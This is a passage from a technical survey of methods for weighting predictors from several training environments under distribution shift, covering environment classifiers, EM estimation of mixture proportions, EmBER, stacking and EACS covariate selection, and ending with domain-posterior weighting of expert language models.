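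When the shares are unequal, the analyst has to divide each Q(k | x) by c_k first. Suppose hospital A provides 9,000 patients and hospital B only 1,000, with older patients again making up 20 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B. A correct classifier gives a probability of 0.69 that an older patient came from A, because A is much larger. Dividing the probabilities for A and B by 0.9 and 0.1, then rescaling them to sum to 1, brings A's weight back to 0.2.

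### What the classifier gains over density estimation

A classifier can give a coefficient near zero to a feature that has the same distribution in every environment, whereas a density model still has to describe that feature. The classifier also uses one set of features for all environments, which avoids the differences in scale that arose when each environment's density came from its own network.

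Cortes and colleagues prove general guarantees based on the Rényi divergence. They also derive finite-sample bounds for conditional maximum entropy models, which are essentially regularised multiclass logistic regressions. They find that these bounds compare favourably with those for kernel density estimation.

A simplified calculation shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose the logarithm of every estimated probability is within s of its true value. Each weight is then off by a factor of at most e^(2s). By the same convexity argument as before, the bound on the loss with z = λ rises from ε to at most e^(2s) ε. For s = 0.1, this is an increase of at most 22 per cent.

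For a regularised logistic model whose feature vectors have bounded length, the estimation error in these logarithms shrinks as 1/√N with N training inputs, regardless of the number of features. The error of a kernel density estimate in d dimensions typically shrinks as N^(−2/(d+4)). With ten covariates, halving the error takes four times as much data for the classifier and 128 times as much for the density estimate. However, the classifier converges at this faster rate to the best model of the chosen logistic form. If no model of that form separates the environments correctly, some error will remain even with more data.

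In experiments on real-world data, Cortes and colleagues found that their method outperformed the density-based rule and other domain adaptation methods.

### Estimating the mixture proportions

The analyst still has to choose values for z. If the test population is a joint mixture, the right choice is z = λ, and the analyst can estimate λ from the classifier's outputs on the unlabelled test sample. The algorithm for estimating λ comes from work on label shift, which has the same form as a covariate mixture, with classes in place of environments.

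Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, study this algorithm, which Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing where each input came from and updating the proportions. In terms of environments, the analyst starts from some positive proportions, such as c_k, and repeats two steps:

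1. For each test input x_i, compute the probability that it came from environment k, given the current proportions: w_k(x_i) = (λ_k / c_k) Q(k | x_i) / Σ_j (λ_j / c_j) Q(j | x_i).
2. Set the new λ_k to the average of w_k(x_i) over the test sample.

Once the proportions settle, the w_k(x) are also the weights for combining the predictors.

In the two-hospital example, half of the test patients are older. If λ_A starts at 0.7, the probability that a younger patient came from A is 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.903. For an older patient, it is 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.368. The average, about 0.636, becomes the new λ_A. The next two steps give 0.589 and 0.558, and λ_A converges to the correct value, 0.5.

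Near the limit, each step removes about a third of the remaining error, so five steps reduce it roughly tenfold. If older patients made up 40 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B, the same reduction would take more than 50 steps. Each step takes little computation, because the amount depends on the number of test inputs and environments but not on the number of covariates.

EM increases the log-likelihood of the test inputs, which up to a constant is

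Σ_i log Σ_k (λ_k / c_k) Q(k | x_i)

Each term is the logarithm of a linear function of λ, so the sum is concave. Alexandari and colleagues conclude that EM reaches the global maximum.

The maximum is at the true proportions only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that among inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.8 for A, 80 per cent really come from A. For example, an overconfident classifier might give A a probability of 0.9 for younger patients and 0.1 for older ones, when the calibrated values are 0.8 and 0.2. If the true λ_A is 0.7, 62 per cent of the test patients are younger, and EM converges to 0.65 because 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.62. If the true λ_A is 0.9, EM converges to 0.8. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, find the same pattern in an example with two normal distributions, where the error grows in proportion to both the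 miscalibration and the distance between the training and test proportions.

Calibration alone isn't enough to determine λ. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but every λ fits the test sample equally well. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the classifier must also be reasonably accurate, an assumption that studies of the method rarely mention.

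Neural networks often need recalibrating, which Alexandari and colleagues do on held-out data by dividing the network's scores by a common constant and adding a separate correction for each class. With this recalibration, EM outperformed two established alternatives on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal images. Alexandari and colleagues also set c_k to the classifier's average output on held-out data instead of the actual share of class k. EM then leaves the proportions unchanged when the test and training populations are the same, even if the classifier is somewhat biased.

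### When the covariates determine the proportions

With two or three environments, the covariate distribution of the test population determines λ if no environment's covariate distribution is a mixture of the others. With four or more, that condition isn't sufficient. Consider four hospitals:

- one admits only younger patients and another only older ones, each with equal numbers of men and women
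- one admits only men and another only women, each with equal numbers of younger and older patients

None of these populations is a mixture of the other three. But an equal mix of the first two hospitals and an equal mix of the last two both have a quarter of their patients in each age-sex group, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two mixtures.

The general condition is that the covariate distributions are linearly independent, so no mixture of some environments has the same distribution as a mixture of others. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) bounds the error when this condition holds and the component distributions are known. For K environments and n test inputs, the total error in the proportions is at most of order √(K log(n/K) / n), multiplied by a constant that is larger when mixtures of different environments are harder to tell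 apart.

That constant can matter more than the sample size. With 100 test patients from the two-hospital example, the standard error of λ_A is about 0.08. If older patients made up 45 per cent of A's patients and 55 per cent of B's, the standard error would be about 0.5, and the estimate would be useless even though λ would still be identifiable.

Ambiguous proportions do harm only if the predictors disagree. In the four-hospital example, a younger man's prediction comes entirely from the younger patients' hospital under one solution and entirely from the men's hospital under the other. If both predictors are accurate for younger men and the shared-conditional assumption holds, the choice makes no difference.

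### A latent state behind inputs and outcomes

Outcomes don't have to mix in the same proportions as covariates, but they might if both have a common cause. In *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*, Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026) assume that each case has an unrecorded latent state u, such as a patient's underlying condition. They also assume that environments differ only in how common each state is, so the distributions of covariates and outcomes for a given state, p(x | u) and p(y | u), are the same in every environment.

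The same covariates can still imply different risks in different environments e:

p(y | x, e) = ∫ p(y | u) p(u | x, e) du

An ambiguous test result, for instance, is more likely to mean infection at a hospital where infection is common. The shared-conditional assumption therefore fails unless the covariates reveal everything about the state that matters for the outcome.

However, the joint mixture assumption can hold. Each environment's joint distribution is ∫ p(u | e) p(x | u) p(y | u) du, which is linear in the prevalences of the states. If the test population's prevalences are a mixture of those in the training environments, its joint distribution of covariates and outcomes is a mixture of theirs in the same proportions. With only two states, this includes every test population where the prevalence of one state lies between its lowest and highest values in training.

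Slavutsky and colleagues' method, EmBER (Empirical-Bayes Environment-Robust), trains four neural networks together. One estimates p(e | x), the weight of each training environment. Another estimates p(y | x, e), the outcome probabilities in each environment. A third, the encoder, takes a case's covariates, outcome and environment and returns a normal distribution for its latent state u. The fourth estimates p(y | u) and is the same for all environments.

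For a new case with an unknown yes-or-no outcome, EmBER computes a prediction as follows:

1. For each training environment, run the encoder twice, once for each possible outcome.
2. Average the two resulting distributions of u, using p(y | x, e) as weights, to obtain q(u | x, e).
3. Convert this distribution into outcome probabilities with p(y | u).
4. Average these probabilities over the training environments, with weights p(e | x).

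The final prediction is Σ_e p(e | x) ∫ p(y | u) q(u | x, e) du. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the recorded outcomes. The bound is higher when the latent state u predicts the outcome well, and lower when the distribution of u inferred with the outcome differs from the one inferred without it.

Except in one simulation, Slavutsky and colleagues trained the first network only to fit the outcomes, not to recognise environments. Its weights therefore need not equal the probability that an input came from each environment, unlike the weights in Cortes and colleagues' rule.

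### Why uniform weights stay biased

Slavutsky and colleagues illustrate the role of the weights with a toy example. The latent state is 0 or 1, and the outcome matches it 90 per cent of the time. A single covariate x lies between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 + 0.85(2x − 1) in state 1 and 1 − 0.85(2x − 1) in state 0, so higher values of x make state 1 more likely.

Suppose that state 1 has a prevalence of 10 per cent in half of the environments and 90 per cent in the other half. For a case with x = 0.85, the probability of a positive outcome is 0.34 in the low-prevalence environments and 0.88 in the high-prevalence ones. Uniform weights give a prediction of 0.61. But such a high x is more common where state 1 is common, so the correct weights are 0.26 for the low-prevalence environments and 0.74 for the high-prevalence ones, which give a prediction of 0.74.

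Slavutsky and colleagues prove that with uniform weights, the prediction converges to the wrong value as the number of training environments, m, grows, as long as the prevalence varies and x is not exactly 0.5. With correct weights, the error shrinks as m^(−1/2). They confirmed this in simulations with up to 5,000 environments, drawing prevalences from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1. Real data sets have far fewer environments. With six environments from this distribution, the average prevalence is typically off by about 0.14.

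The prediction of 0.74 is also an average over all the environments a case might come from. If state 1 has a prevalence of 30 per cent in the test population, the correct probability for x = 0.85 is 0.60. This population is a 75:25 mixture of the low- and high-prevalence environments. EM could estimate those proportions from the unlabelled test sample, and the joint mixture weights would then give exactly 0.60. EmBER treats each test input separately and makes no such adjustment.

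Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, also point out that a weighted average over training environments can at best recover the right prediction for a case from one of those environments, which may differ from the right average over new ones. They instead represent each environment's effect as a random shift in the predictor's score. They estimate how much the shift varies and average over its whole distribution, including values that no training environment had.

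### EmBER on simulated and real data

Slavutsky and colleagues compared EmBER with four baselines. One was a single model fitted to the pooled data. The others were invariant risk minimisation (IRM), V-REx and Fishr, which also fit a single model but penalise differences between environments. IRM aims to learn features for which the same final predictor is best in every environment. V-REx penalises differences in loss, and Fishr penalises differences in the variance of the loss gradients.

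In the main simulation, the two most informative covariates predict opposite outcomes in neighbouring environments, and a third weakly indicates which environment the data come from. After training on six environments, EmBER predicted 92.8 per cent of outcomes correctly in new ones, compared with 93.4 per cent for the best possible predictor and 57 to 58 per cent for the baselines.

This result depended on the weights. In a version with a slightly stronger clue, EmBER's cross-entropy rose from 0.30 to 0.66 when Slavutsky and colleagues substituted uniform weights at prediction time. Uniform weights did no better (0.67) even when combined with the exact distribution of the latent state in each environment.

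With 36 training environments, EmBER's advantage nearly disappeared, with a cross-entropy of 0.252 compared with 0.265 for the pooled model. Both methods estimate p(y | x), which a flexible model can learn directly from enough pooled data. The baselines' poor results with six environments may therefore partly reflect short training, since each small network made only ten passes through 3,000 cases. With 1,000 covariates, most of them noise, every method's accuracy fell to about 53 per cent.

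The three real-data tasks were distinguishing quasars from stars across regions of the sky, detecting colorectal cancer from gut bacteria across study cohorts, and predicting sepsis in intensive care across hospital units. For sepsis, the table gives the AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't.

| Task and measure | EmBER | Pooled model | Best other baseline |
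|---|---|---|---|
| Quasars: cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.390 | 0.382 (V-REx) |
| Quasars: accuracy (%) | 92.1 | 89.7 | 89.4 (Fishr) |
| Microbiomes: cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.850 | 1.685 | 0.903 (V-REx) |
| Microbiomes: accuracy (%) | 59.1 | 58.7 | 58.8 (IRM) |
| Sepsis: AUROC (higher is better) | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.724 (IRM) |

The clearest result is for quasars, where the covariates were an object's brightness and colours, and the environments were bands of the sky at different distances from the plane of the Milky Way. For every object in the held-out band, the largest weight went to the same training environment, the one whose covariates were distributed most like those of the test objects. The weights identified a similar environment for the whole population but hardly distinguished between individual objects.

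On the microbiome data, which had only three training cohorts, no method was useful. Predicting a probability of 0.5 for every person would give a cross-entropy of 0.693, lower than any result in the table. EmBER's predictions were less badly overconfident than the pooled model's, but its accuracy was almost the same, and its lead over V-REx in cross-entropy was not statistically significant.

The models used measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether a patient would develop sepsis later. EmBER did significantly better than every baseline except IRM.

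Each of these tasks had only one held-out environment, so the results provide little evidence about average performance in new environments. Slavutsky and colleagues tested uniform weights only in simulation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on real data came from the weights and how much from the rest of the model.

### When the environments are too distinct

With many covariates, small differences between environments add up until a classifier can identify the origin of almost every input. If two hospitals differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of 1,000 independent, normally distributed measurements, no single measurement distinguishes them well, but a correct classifier assigns a probability of 0.993 to the typical patient's own hospital. The weighted average then becomes hard routing, where the prediction for each input comes almost entirely from one model.

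Hard routing is right for a joint mixture, because each test patient is then statistically just like the patients of one training hospital. A new hospital may not be such a mixture. If its average on every measurement lies halfway between those of the two training hospitals, the classifier still gives nearly half of its patients a weight above 0.9 on one model or the other, even though an even blend might seem natural. Which model a patient's weight favours depends on chance variation in their measurements.

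The features that identify an environment may also be unrelated to the outcome. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) examines microscope slides of stomach tissue, using features from a large pretrained image model. A simple classifier identified a slide's hospital from these features with 91.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing the most common hospital. Two hospitals with higher-magnification scanners stood out clearly. If a new hospital had the same scanner as hospital A but patients like hospital B's, such a classifier might put nearly all the weight on A's model.

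Subtracting each hospital's average features from its own slides reduced the classifier's accuracy to 70.9 per cent. The subtraction requires only unlabelled slides, so an analyst can do it for a new hospital too. Removing more of the differences between hospitals did not improve performance on the main classification task, which suggests that the remaining differences were irrelevant to it. However, subtracting averages can remove relevant differences. If one hospital treats more advanced disease, the subtraction removes part of that difference along with the effect of the scanner.

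EmBER may be less prone to this problem because it learns its weights from outcomes. Training doesn't directly reward its classifier for identifying a scanner when doing so doesn't help predict those outcomes.

### Inputs unlike any environment

Like the density-based rule, the classifier can put nearly all the weight on one predictor even when an input resembles none of the environments. For instance, if patients' ages are normally distributed with a mean of 40 at hospital A and 60 at hospital B, and a standard deviation of 10 years at both, the log-odds in favour of B at age x are 0.2(x − 50). For a five-year-old, the log-odds are −9, so A's model gets a weight of 0.9999, although hospital A has treated almost no children.

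Better calibration would not help here, because if the child must have come from one of the two hospitals, A is in fact far more likely. The problem would be visible in the densities, which are both close to zero at age five, but the classifier estimates only their ratio.

Neural networks can be highly confident even where the true probabilities are less extreme. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a common type built from piecewise linear functions. Under a mild condition, moving far enough from the training data in almost any direction brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

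The estimated mixture proportions can stay accurate even if a few test inputs are unfamiliar. Lecestre considers a test sample in which a share λ_0 of the inputs comes from no known environment. Whatever these inputs look like, they increase the bound on the squared error in the known environments' proportions by at most a constant times λ_0. This limits the error in the weights for the remaining inputs, but the unfamiliar inputs still get a confident prediction from whichever model the classifier favours.

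One remedy is to add a "none of these" class to the classifier. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a version for ReLU networks in which this class provably gets the highest probability for inputs far enough from the training data. An analyst could then withhold a prediction or refer the case to a doctor. The proof covers only distant inputs, so the classifier may still confidently assign a patient to one of the training hospitals when that patient differs less sharply from the patients at all of them.

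## Learning the weights on held-out environments

An environment classifier estimates where an input came from, which is only indirect evidence about whose prediction to trust. With several labelled environments, an analyst can test that evidence. Suppose hospitals A, B and C all have outcomes. The analyst hides C's outcomes, weights the models from A and B using C's covariates alone, and then compares the combined predictions with what happened to C's patients. Repeating this with A and then B as the hidden hospital gives a score for any weighting rule, and the analyst can look for the rule with the lowest total loss:

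minimise over θ: Σ_i E_i[ℓ(Σ_{k≠i} w_k(x; θ) f_k(x), y)]

Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the rule, and the inner sum leaves out the predictor of the hidden environment i.

This kind of training can correct the scanner problem described earlier, but only if the training hospitals include two that share a scanner and whose patients face different risks. When one of the two is held out, a rule that relies on scanner features predicts badly for it, so training reduces the influence of those features.

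This approach assumes that past and future studies are all independent draws from one distribution over populations, an assumption that Ren, Patil and colleagues (2020) call exchangeability in *Cross-study Learning for Generalist and Specialist Predictions*. They note that it may be inadequate when, for example, the data sets come from successive points in time.

### A learned distance from an input to an environment

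Guo, Shah and Barzilay (2018), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation with Mixture of Experts*, use held-out environments to learn a distance between a single input and a whole environment. A neural network, the encoder, turns each input x into a vector E(x), and each environment has its own classifier that works on these vectors. The distance from x to environment k is

d_k(x) = √[(E(x) − μ_k)ᵀ M_k (E(x) − μ_k)]

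where μ_k is the average vector in environment k and the matrix M_k determines how much each direction counts. In the standard version, the Mahalanobis distance, M_k is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Guo and colleagues learn it instead, because inverting the covariance matrix is slow and numerically unstable.

A confidence score e_k(x) then gives the input-level weights exp(e_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(e_j(x)). For part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, the score is −d_k(x). A word at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from three environments gets weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

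For positive and negative reviews, the centre of an environment tends to lie near the boundary between the two classes, where the environment's classifier is least certain. Guo and colleagues therefore score an input by the absolute difference between its distances to the positive and the negative reviews, |d(x, k⁺) − d(x, k⁻)|. They expect this score to be low for inputs far from the environment, but if both distances use the same matrix, an input far out along the line through the two class centres gets the highest possible score.

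Training treats each environment in turn as the unlabelled one and minimises the cross-entropy of the combined prediction from the other environments' classifiers. Other loss terms train each classifier on its own environment and favour weights concentrated on a few environments. An optional term makes the encoded test inputs resemble the encoded training inputs. The held-out environment's labels still help to train the encoder that all the classifiers share, so the environment is only partly held out.

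The experiments used small networks and are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows average accuracy without the optional term. The best single environment is the one that did best on the test labels, which an analyst would not have.

| Task | Best single environment (%) | One model on pooled data (%) | Learned weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, word and word-pair frequencies | 82.25 | 83.18 | 84.34 |
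| Amazon reviews, word sequences | 86.58 | 87.94 | 88.76 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 88.15 | 88.76 | 90.22 |

When every method also aligned its encoding with unlabelled test reviews, the lead over the pooled model shrank to 0.56 points on the first review data set and 0.20 on the second.

In the tagging experiment, Guo and colleagues deliberately added an unsuitable environment, Twitter messages, to training data from emails and blogs, and tested on web answers, product reviews and newsgroups. Twitter's learned weight was only 5 to 6 per cent. Tripling the number of Twitter messages lowered the pooled model's accuracy on web answers from 89.0 to 86.9 per cent, while the weighted model's rose from 89.8 to 90.9 per cent (both with alignment). Leaving Twitter out of the pooled data would have given an average accuracy of 89.83 per cent, so most of the 1.46-point lead in the table came from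 avoiding the damage done by that one environment.

Guo and colleagues did not compare the learned weights with an equal average of the same classifiers, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed. For tagging, they also tuned the models on labelled validation data from the test domains.

### Stacking

Stacking gives the model from each environment a single population-level weight. Patil and Parmigiani proposed the multi-study version in 2018. *Optimal Ensemble Construction for Multi-Study Prediction* (Loewinger, Acosta Nunez and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The analyst fits one model per study, applies every model to every study, and regresses all the observed outcomes on the predictions. The regression coefficients, often restricted to be non-negative, become the weights. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) explains that models receive larger weights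 mainly for predicting well outside the study they were trained on.

But each model also makes predictions for the study it was trained on, where its errors are misleadingly small. Ren and colleagues work through a simple case with two studies and no covariates. Outcomes in study k have mean μ_k and variance 1, the means vary between studies with variance σ², and each predictor is just its study's average outcome. With σ² = 1 and very large studies, an equal average of the two predictors has an expected squared error of 1.5 in the two studies and 2.5 in a new one. Adding more patients does not close this gap, because it comes from the difference between studies.

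Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out some patients from every study, doesn't close the gap either. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with three studies of 10,000 patients each. Two have exactly the average relation between covariates and outcomes, and the third differs. Since the third study's model predicts that study's held-out patients best, it gets about a third of the weight. When Ren and colleagues held out whole studies instead, the combined predictor came close to the best one for new studies.

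Stacking doesn't use the test population's covariates, so every new population gets the same weights. *Multi-source domain adaptation for regression* (Wu, Parmigiani and Ren, 2023) points out that if most of the training studies are alike but differ from the test population, stacking gives them nearly all the weight, even when another study matches the test population exactly.

### Stacking weights compared with similarity weights

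Wu and colleagues therefore compare stacking with weights that depend on the test population. They first adapt each study's predictor to the test covariates. This involves reweighting the study's patients to reflect the estimated distribution of outcomes in the test population, and transforming the covariates so that the two populations look alike for a given outcome. They then compute three sets of population-level weights:

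- Stacking weights come from a regression like the one above, in which each predictor is adapted to the study where it makes predictions.
- Similarity weights are proportional to 1/J_k, where J_k is the reweighted squared error of predictor k on its own study after adaptation.
- Combined weights minimise (1 − γ) times the stacking loss plus γ times the squared distance from the similarity weights.

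Wu and colleagues argue that cross-validation can't determine γ, because the test population differs from the studies. They set γ to the gap between the largest and smallest similarity weights, so that similarity counts for more when some studies adapt much better than others.

The similarity weights measure resemblance only indirectly. A low J_k can mean that study k adapts well to the test population, but it can also mean that outcomes in study k are easy to fit, perhaps because the study is small.

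In simulations with three training populations, all three kinds of weights gave lower errors than a model fitted to the merged data, even when the populations differed greatly. Similarity weights had a slightly lower typical error than stacking, but their errors varied more between simulations. Ordinary stacking, without adaptation, did about as well as merging, so most of the improvement came from adapting the predictors.

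Wu and colleagues predicted women's cholesterol levels from their gut bacteria, treating each of three studies in turn as the test population. The Qin study had 151 women, the Karlsson study 145 and the Heintz-Buschart study 32. The table gives the root mean squared errors.

| Test study | Merged data | Stacking, no adaptation | Stacking | Similarity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | 52.6 | 51.4 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 41.0 |
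| Karlsson | 51.3 | 57.4 | 48.4 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| Heintz-Buschart | 41.4 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 72.7 | 46.7 |

Similarity weights did worse than merging in two of the three cases, and very badly in one. In the Karlsson case, the combined weights had the same error as the similarity weights. That would happen if the similarity weights put nearly all the weight on one study, because γ would then be close to 1 and the stacking loss would have little effect. The formula therefore relies most on the similarity weights when they are most extreme, whether or not they are right.

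The Heintz-Buschart study lies between the other two in the main patterns of bacterial abundance. Wu and colleagues suggest that merging those two may therefore have already captured the useful information, and that adaptation may have only added noise.

Two training studies also provide very little to learn the weights from. Holding one out leaves a single model, so there are no weights to compare, and the stacking regression has to include each model's predictions for the study it was trained on.

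### Choosing covariates from a summary of the population

A predictor can also become unreliable when one of its covariates changes meaning. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) proposes EACS, a method that chooses which covariates to use based on their distribution in the test data.

Their running example has a recorded cause C of the outcome, an unrecorded cause U, and a covariate X that reflects both:

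Y = U + C + noise
X = U − C + noise

For example, U could be the severity of an illness and X a laboratory measurement. All the variables on the right have mean 0 and variance 1. Since X + C equals U plus noise, X is a proxy for U. In training data where nothing has changed, the best linear predictor from C alone is C, with a mean squared error of 2. The best from X and C together is C + 0.5(X + C), with an error of 1.5.

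If the laboratory's instrument becomes less precise and adds noise of variance v to X, the error of the second predictor rises to 1.5 + v/4. Once v exceeds 2, the analyst predicts better without X. The analyst can detect this change from the unlabelled covariates, because the variance of X minus the variance of C rises from 2 to more than 4.

General dissimilarity from the training data would be a poor guide here. If the mean of U rises by 4, so does the mean of X, and the population looks very unlike the training data. But X becomes more useful, because it reflects part of the increase in U. The error is 5.5 with X and 18 without it.

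EACS learns from the training environments which changes matter:

1. Choose a set of candidate covariate subsets, and fit one predictor for each subset to the pooled labelled data.
2. For each training environment, compute a summary of its covariates, such as their standard deviations and correlations, and measure the error of every predictor on its outcomes.
3. Fit a model, the gate, that converts a summary into weights on the predictors. Choose it to minimise the weighted error, averaged over environments.
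4. For the test population, compute the same summary from the unlabelled covariates. Use the predictor with the largest weight, or the weighted average of all of them.

Each predictor here is fitted to all the training data, not to a single environment. The separate environments are used only to train the gate, which learns when each covariate helps. A second version, for many covariates, multiplies each covariate by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the summary, and trains everything together.

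Zuo and Wang tested the first version on the running example with three types of shift: a change in the mean of U, noise added to C, and noise added to X. The shift strength, meaning the size of the change in the mean or the standard deviation of the added noise, went up to 4. The gate was a small decision tree. The table gives mean squared errors in new environments.

| Training conditions | EACS | Always C only | Always C and X |
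|---|---|---|---|
| 20 environments per shift type | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| 5 environments per shift type | 2.15 | 3.38 | 2.30 |
| 5 per shift type, very noisy outcomes | 2.80 | 3.52 | 2.49 |
| Summary contains only the spread of C | 2.36 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Shifts up to half the test strength | 2.10 | 3.49 | 2.33 |
| No shifts in training | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |

Five environments per type were enough when outcomes had little noise. With noisy outcomes, keeping X everywhere was safer than learning when to drop it.

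Zuo and Wang also compare EACS with a contextual predictor, whose coefficients all vary with the summary. In the setting of the first row, the contextual predictor had a lower error than EACS (1.81 compared with 2.11) because the best coefficient on X falls gradually as X gets noisier. But adding eight irrelevant covariates raised the contextual predictor's error to 3.02, and that of EACS only to 2.15. Without shifts in training, the contextual predictor's error was 3.45 because it had to extrapolate, whereas EACS can only choose or average predictors fitted to the pooled data.

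The improvements on real data were modest. In the first application, Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather covariates, treating each of 730 days as an environment. EACS had a mean squared error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for a single regression on all four covariates and 30.37 for the contextual predictor. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only covariates whose relation to the outcome is stable across environments, found no acceptable set of covariates, so it predicted the average, with an error of 47.44.

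The second application was to predict log income in 50 US states and Puerto Rico from 590 covariate columns. EACS reached 0.6140 and the contextual predictor 0.6134, compared with 0.6165 for a single regression. These differences are small relative to the variation between groups of held-out states.

### Two shifts with the same covariate trace

EACS depends on harmful shifts changing the covariate distribution differently from harmless ones, and Zuo and Wang construct a case where both change it in the same way. Adding noise to the unrecorded cause U increases the variance of X, and adding the same amount of noise to X itself has the same effect. Neither change affects C or the covariance between C and X, and since all the variables are normally distributed, the two covariate distributions are identical.

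Yet the analyst should keep X when U varies more, because X then tracks a larger part of what drives the outcome. When the extra variation is measurement noise, it is unrelated to the outcome, and if there is enough of it, the analyst should drop X. Changes in the mean cause the same difficulty, because raising the mean of U has the same effect on the covariates as raising the mean of X. The table applies Zuo and Wang's formulas to the two predictors above.

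| Change in the test population | Trace in the covariates | Error with C only | Error with C and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 8 added to U | Variance of X rises from 3 to 11 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Noise of variance 8 added to X | Variance of X rises from 3 to 11 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Mean of U raised by 4 | Mean of X rises from 0 to 4 | 18.0 | 5.5 |
| Mean of X raised by 4 | Mean of X rises from 0 to 4 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

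In simulations of each pair, Zuo and Wang trained EACS on environments with both kinds of shift and included the covariate means in the summary. EACS chose each predictor with the same probability under both shifts, so its error always lay between the errors of the two fixed predictors.

How EACS weights the predictors depends on how often each shift occurred in training. Suppose that, among the training environments where X has the larger variance, a share p had noise on U and the rest had noise on X. Using C alone gives an average error of 10p + 2(1 − p), compared with 3.5 for using both covariates, so a gate that minimises the average error drops X only if p is below about 0.19. This is reasonable if new environments have the same mix of causes, but it does not identify the cause in a particular environment.

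The contextual predictor has the same limit. The best coefficient on X + C is 0.9 if the noise is in U and 0.1 if it is in X, and no function of the covariate distribution can equal both. This is an example of the general result that unlabelled data cannot determine outcomes without an assumption about the shift. Zuo and Wang suggest using outside knowledge of which changes are possible. For example, if the laboratory has just replaced its instrument, measurement error becomes the more likely explanation.

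They also give a condition under which the problem does not arise. In a linear causal model where shifts only change means or add independent noise, the means and covariances of the covariates are enough to identify the best predictor if any two shifts that change them in the same way also have the same effect on the outcome's mean and its covariance with the covariates. Only an unrecorded cause can violate this condition, since a change to a recorded covariate is directly visible. An analyst can't check the condition from the data, because it concerns unrecorded variables.

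### How many environments, and of what kind

For learning the weights, each environment is roughly one example, however many patients it contains. Zuo and Wang bound the error of the learned gate relative to the best gate of its type. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound on the excess error includes the term

2√[log(1/δ) / (2m)]

where m is the number of training environments and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05, this term is 1.09 for 5 environments, which guarantees nothing, 0.32 for 60 and 0.09 for 730. Bringing it below 0.1 takes about 600 environments. Another term grows with the variety of gates under consideration, and only a third shrinks as the number of patients per environment increases. The simulations show that far fewer environments can suffice in practice when the gate is a small tree that chooses among four predictors.

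The methods of Guo and Wu and their colleagues have far fewer held-out environments to learn from. With three labelled environments, hiding each one in turn gives only three exercises, and in each the rule divides the weight between the two remaining predictors. Thousands of reviews make each exercise more precise, but they do not show how the rule would perform in a fourth kind of environment.

The environments also have to include the right kinds of shift, though not necessarily at full strength. In the simulations, training on shifts of up to half the test strength was enough. The training noise had standard deviations from 0 to 2, and keeping X was already worse than dropping it at about 1.6. Without any shifts in training, the gate could not learn when to drop X, and EACS did exactly as well as always keeping it.

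A summary outside the training range can do more damage if the coefficients depend on it. In the income data, Zuo and Wang also tried a fixed summary of averages, standard deviations and category shares. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states, and the contextual predictor's mean squared error there was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for a single regression. EACS, the restricted method, had an error of 0.89, so adapting to the covariates did some harm there too.

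A new kind of shift may also produce a summary similar to those seen in training. Suppose that whenever X varied more across the training environments, it was because U varied more. A contextual predictor would correctly learn to rely more on X when its variance is high, with a coefficient of 0.9 on X + C when the variance is 11. If a faulty instrument produced the same variance in a new population, the error would be 8.3, compared with 2.0 for the predictor that ignores X. Testing on held-out environments would not have revealed this problem, because the rule would have worked in all of them.

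## Combining language models trained on separate domains

Unlike in the cases so far, an analyst working with text sees some outcomes from the test population while making predictions. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, and the actual word then becomes part of the input for the next prediction. An analyst with separate models for medical papers, court opinions and product reviews can therefore, without labelling an unfamiliar document, check how well each model has predicted the start of it and weight the models accordingly for the rest.

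An expert language model, or expert, is a language model trained on one text domain. Each domain is a training environment, and most of this work defines domains by source, such as a collection of court opinions. The models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.

### The domain posterior

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMIX Layers*, derive the weights from Bayes' rule. Let p_k(x_t | x_<t) be the probability that expert k gives to the next token x_t after the preceding text x_<t. If the document comes from one of the K domains, and domain k has prior probability π_k, then

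p(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_k p(D = k | x_<t) p_k(x_t | x_<t)

where the weight on expert k is the domain posterior:

p(D = k | x_<t) = π_k p_k(x_<t) / Σ_j π_j p_j(x_<t)

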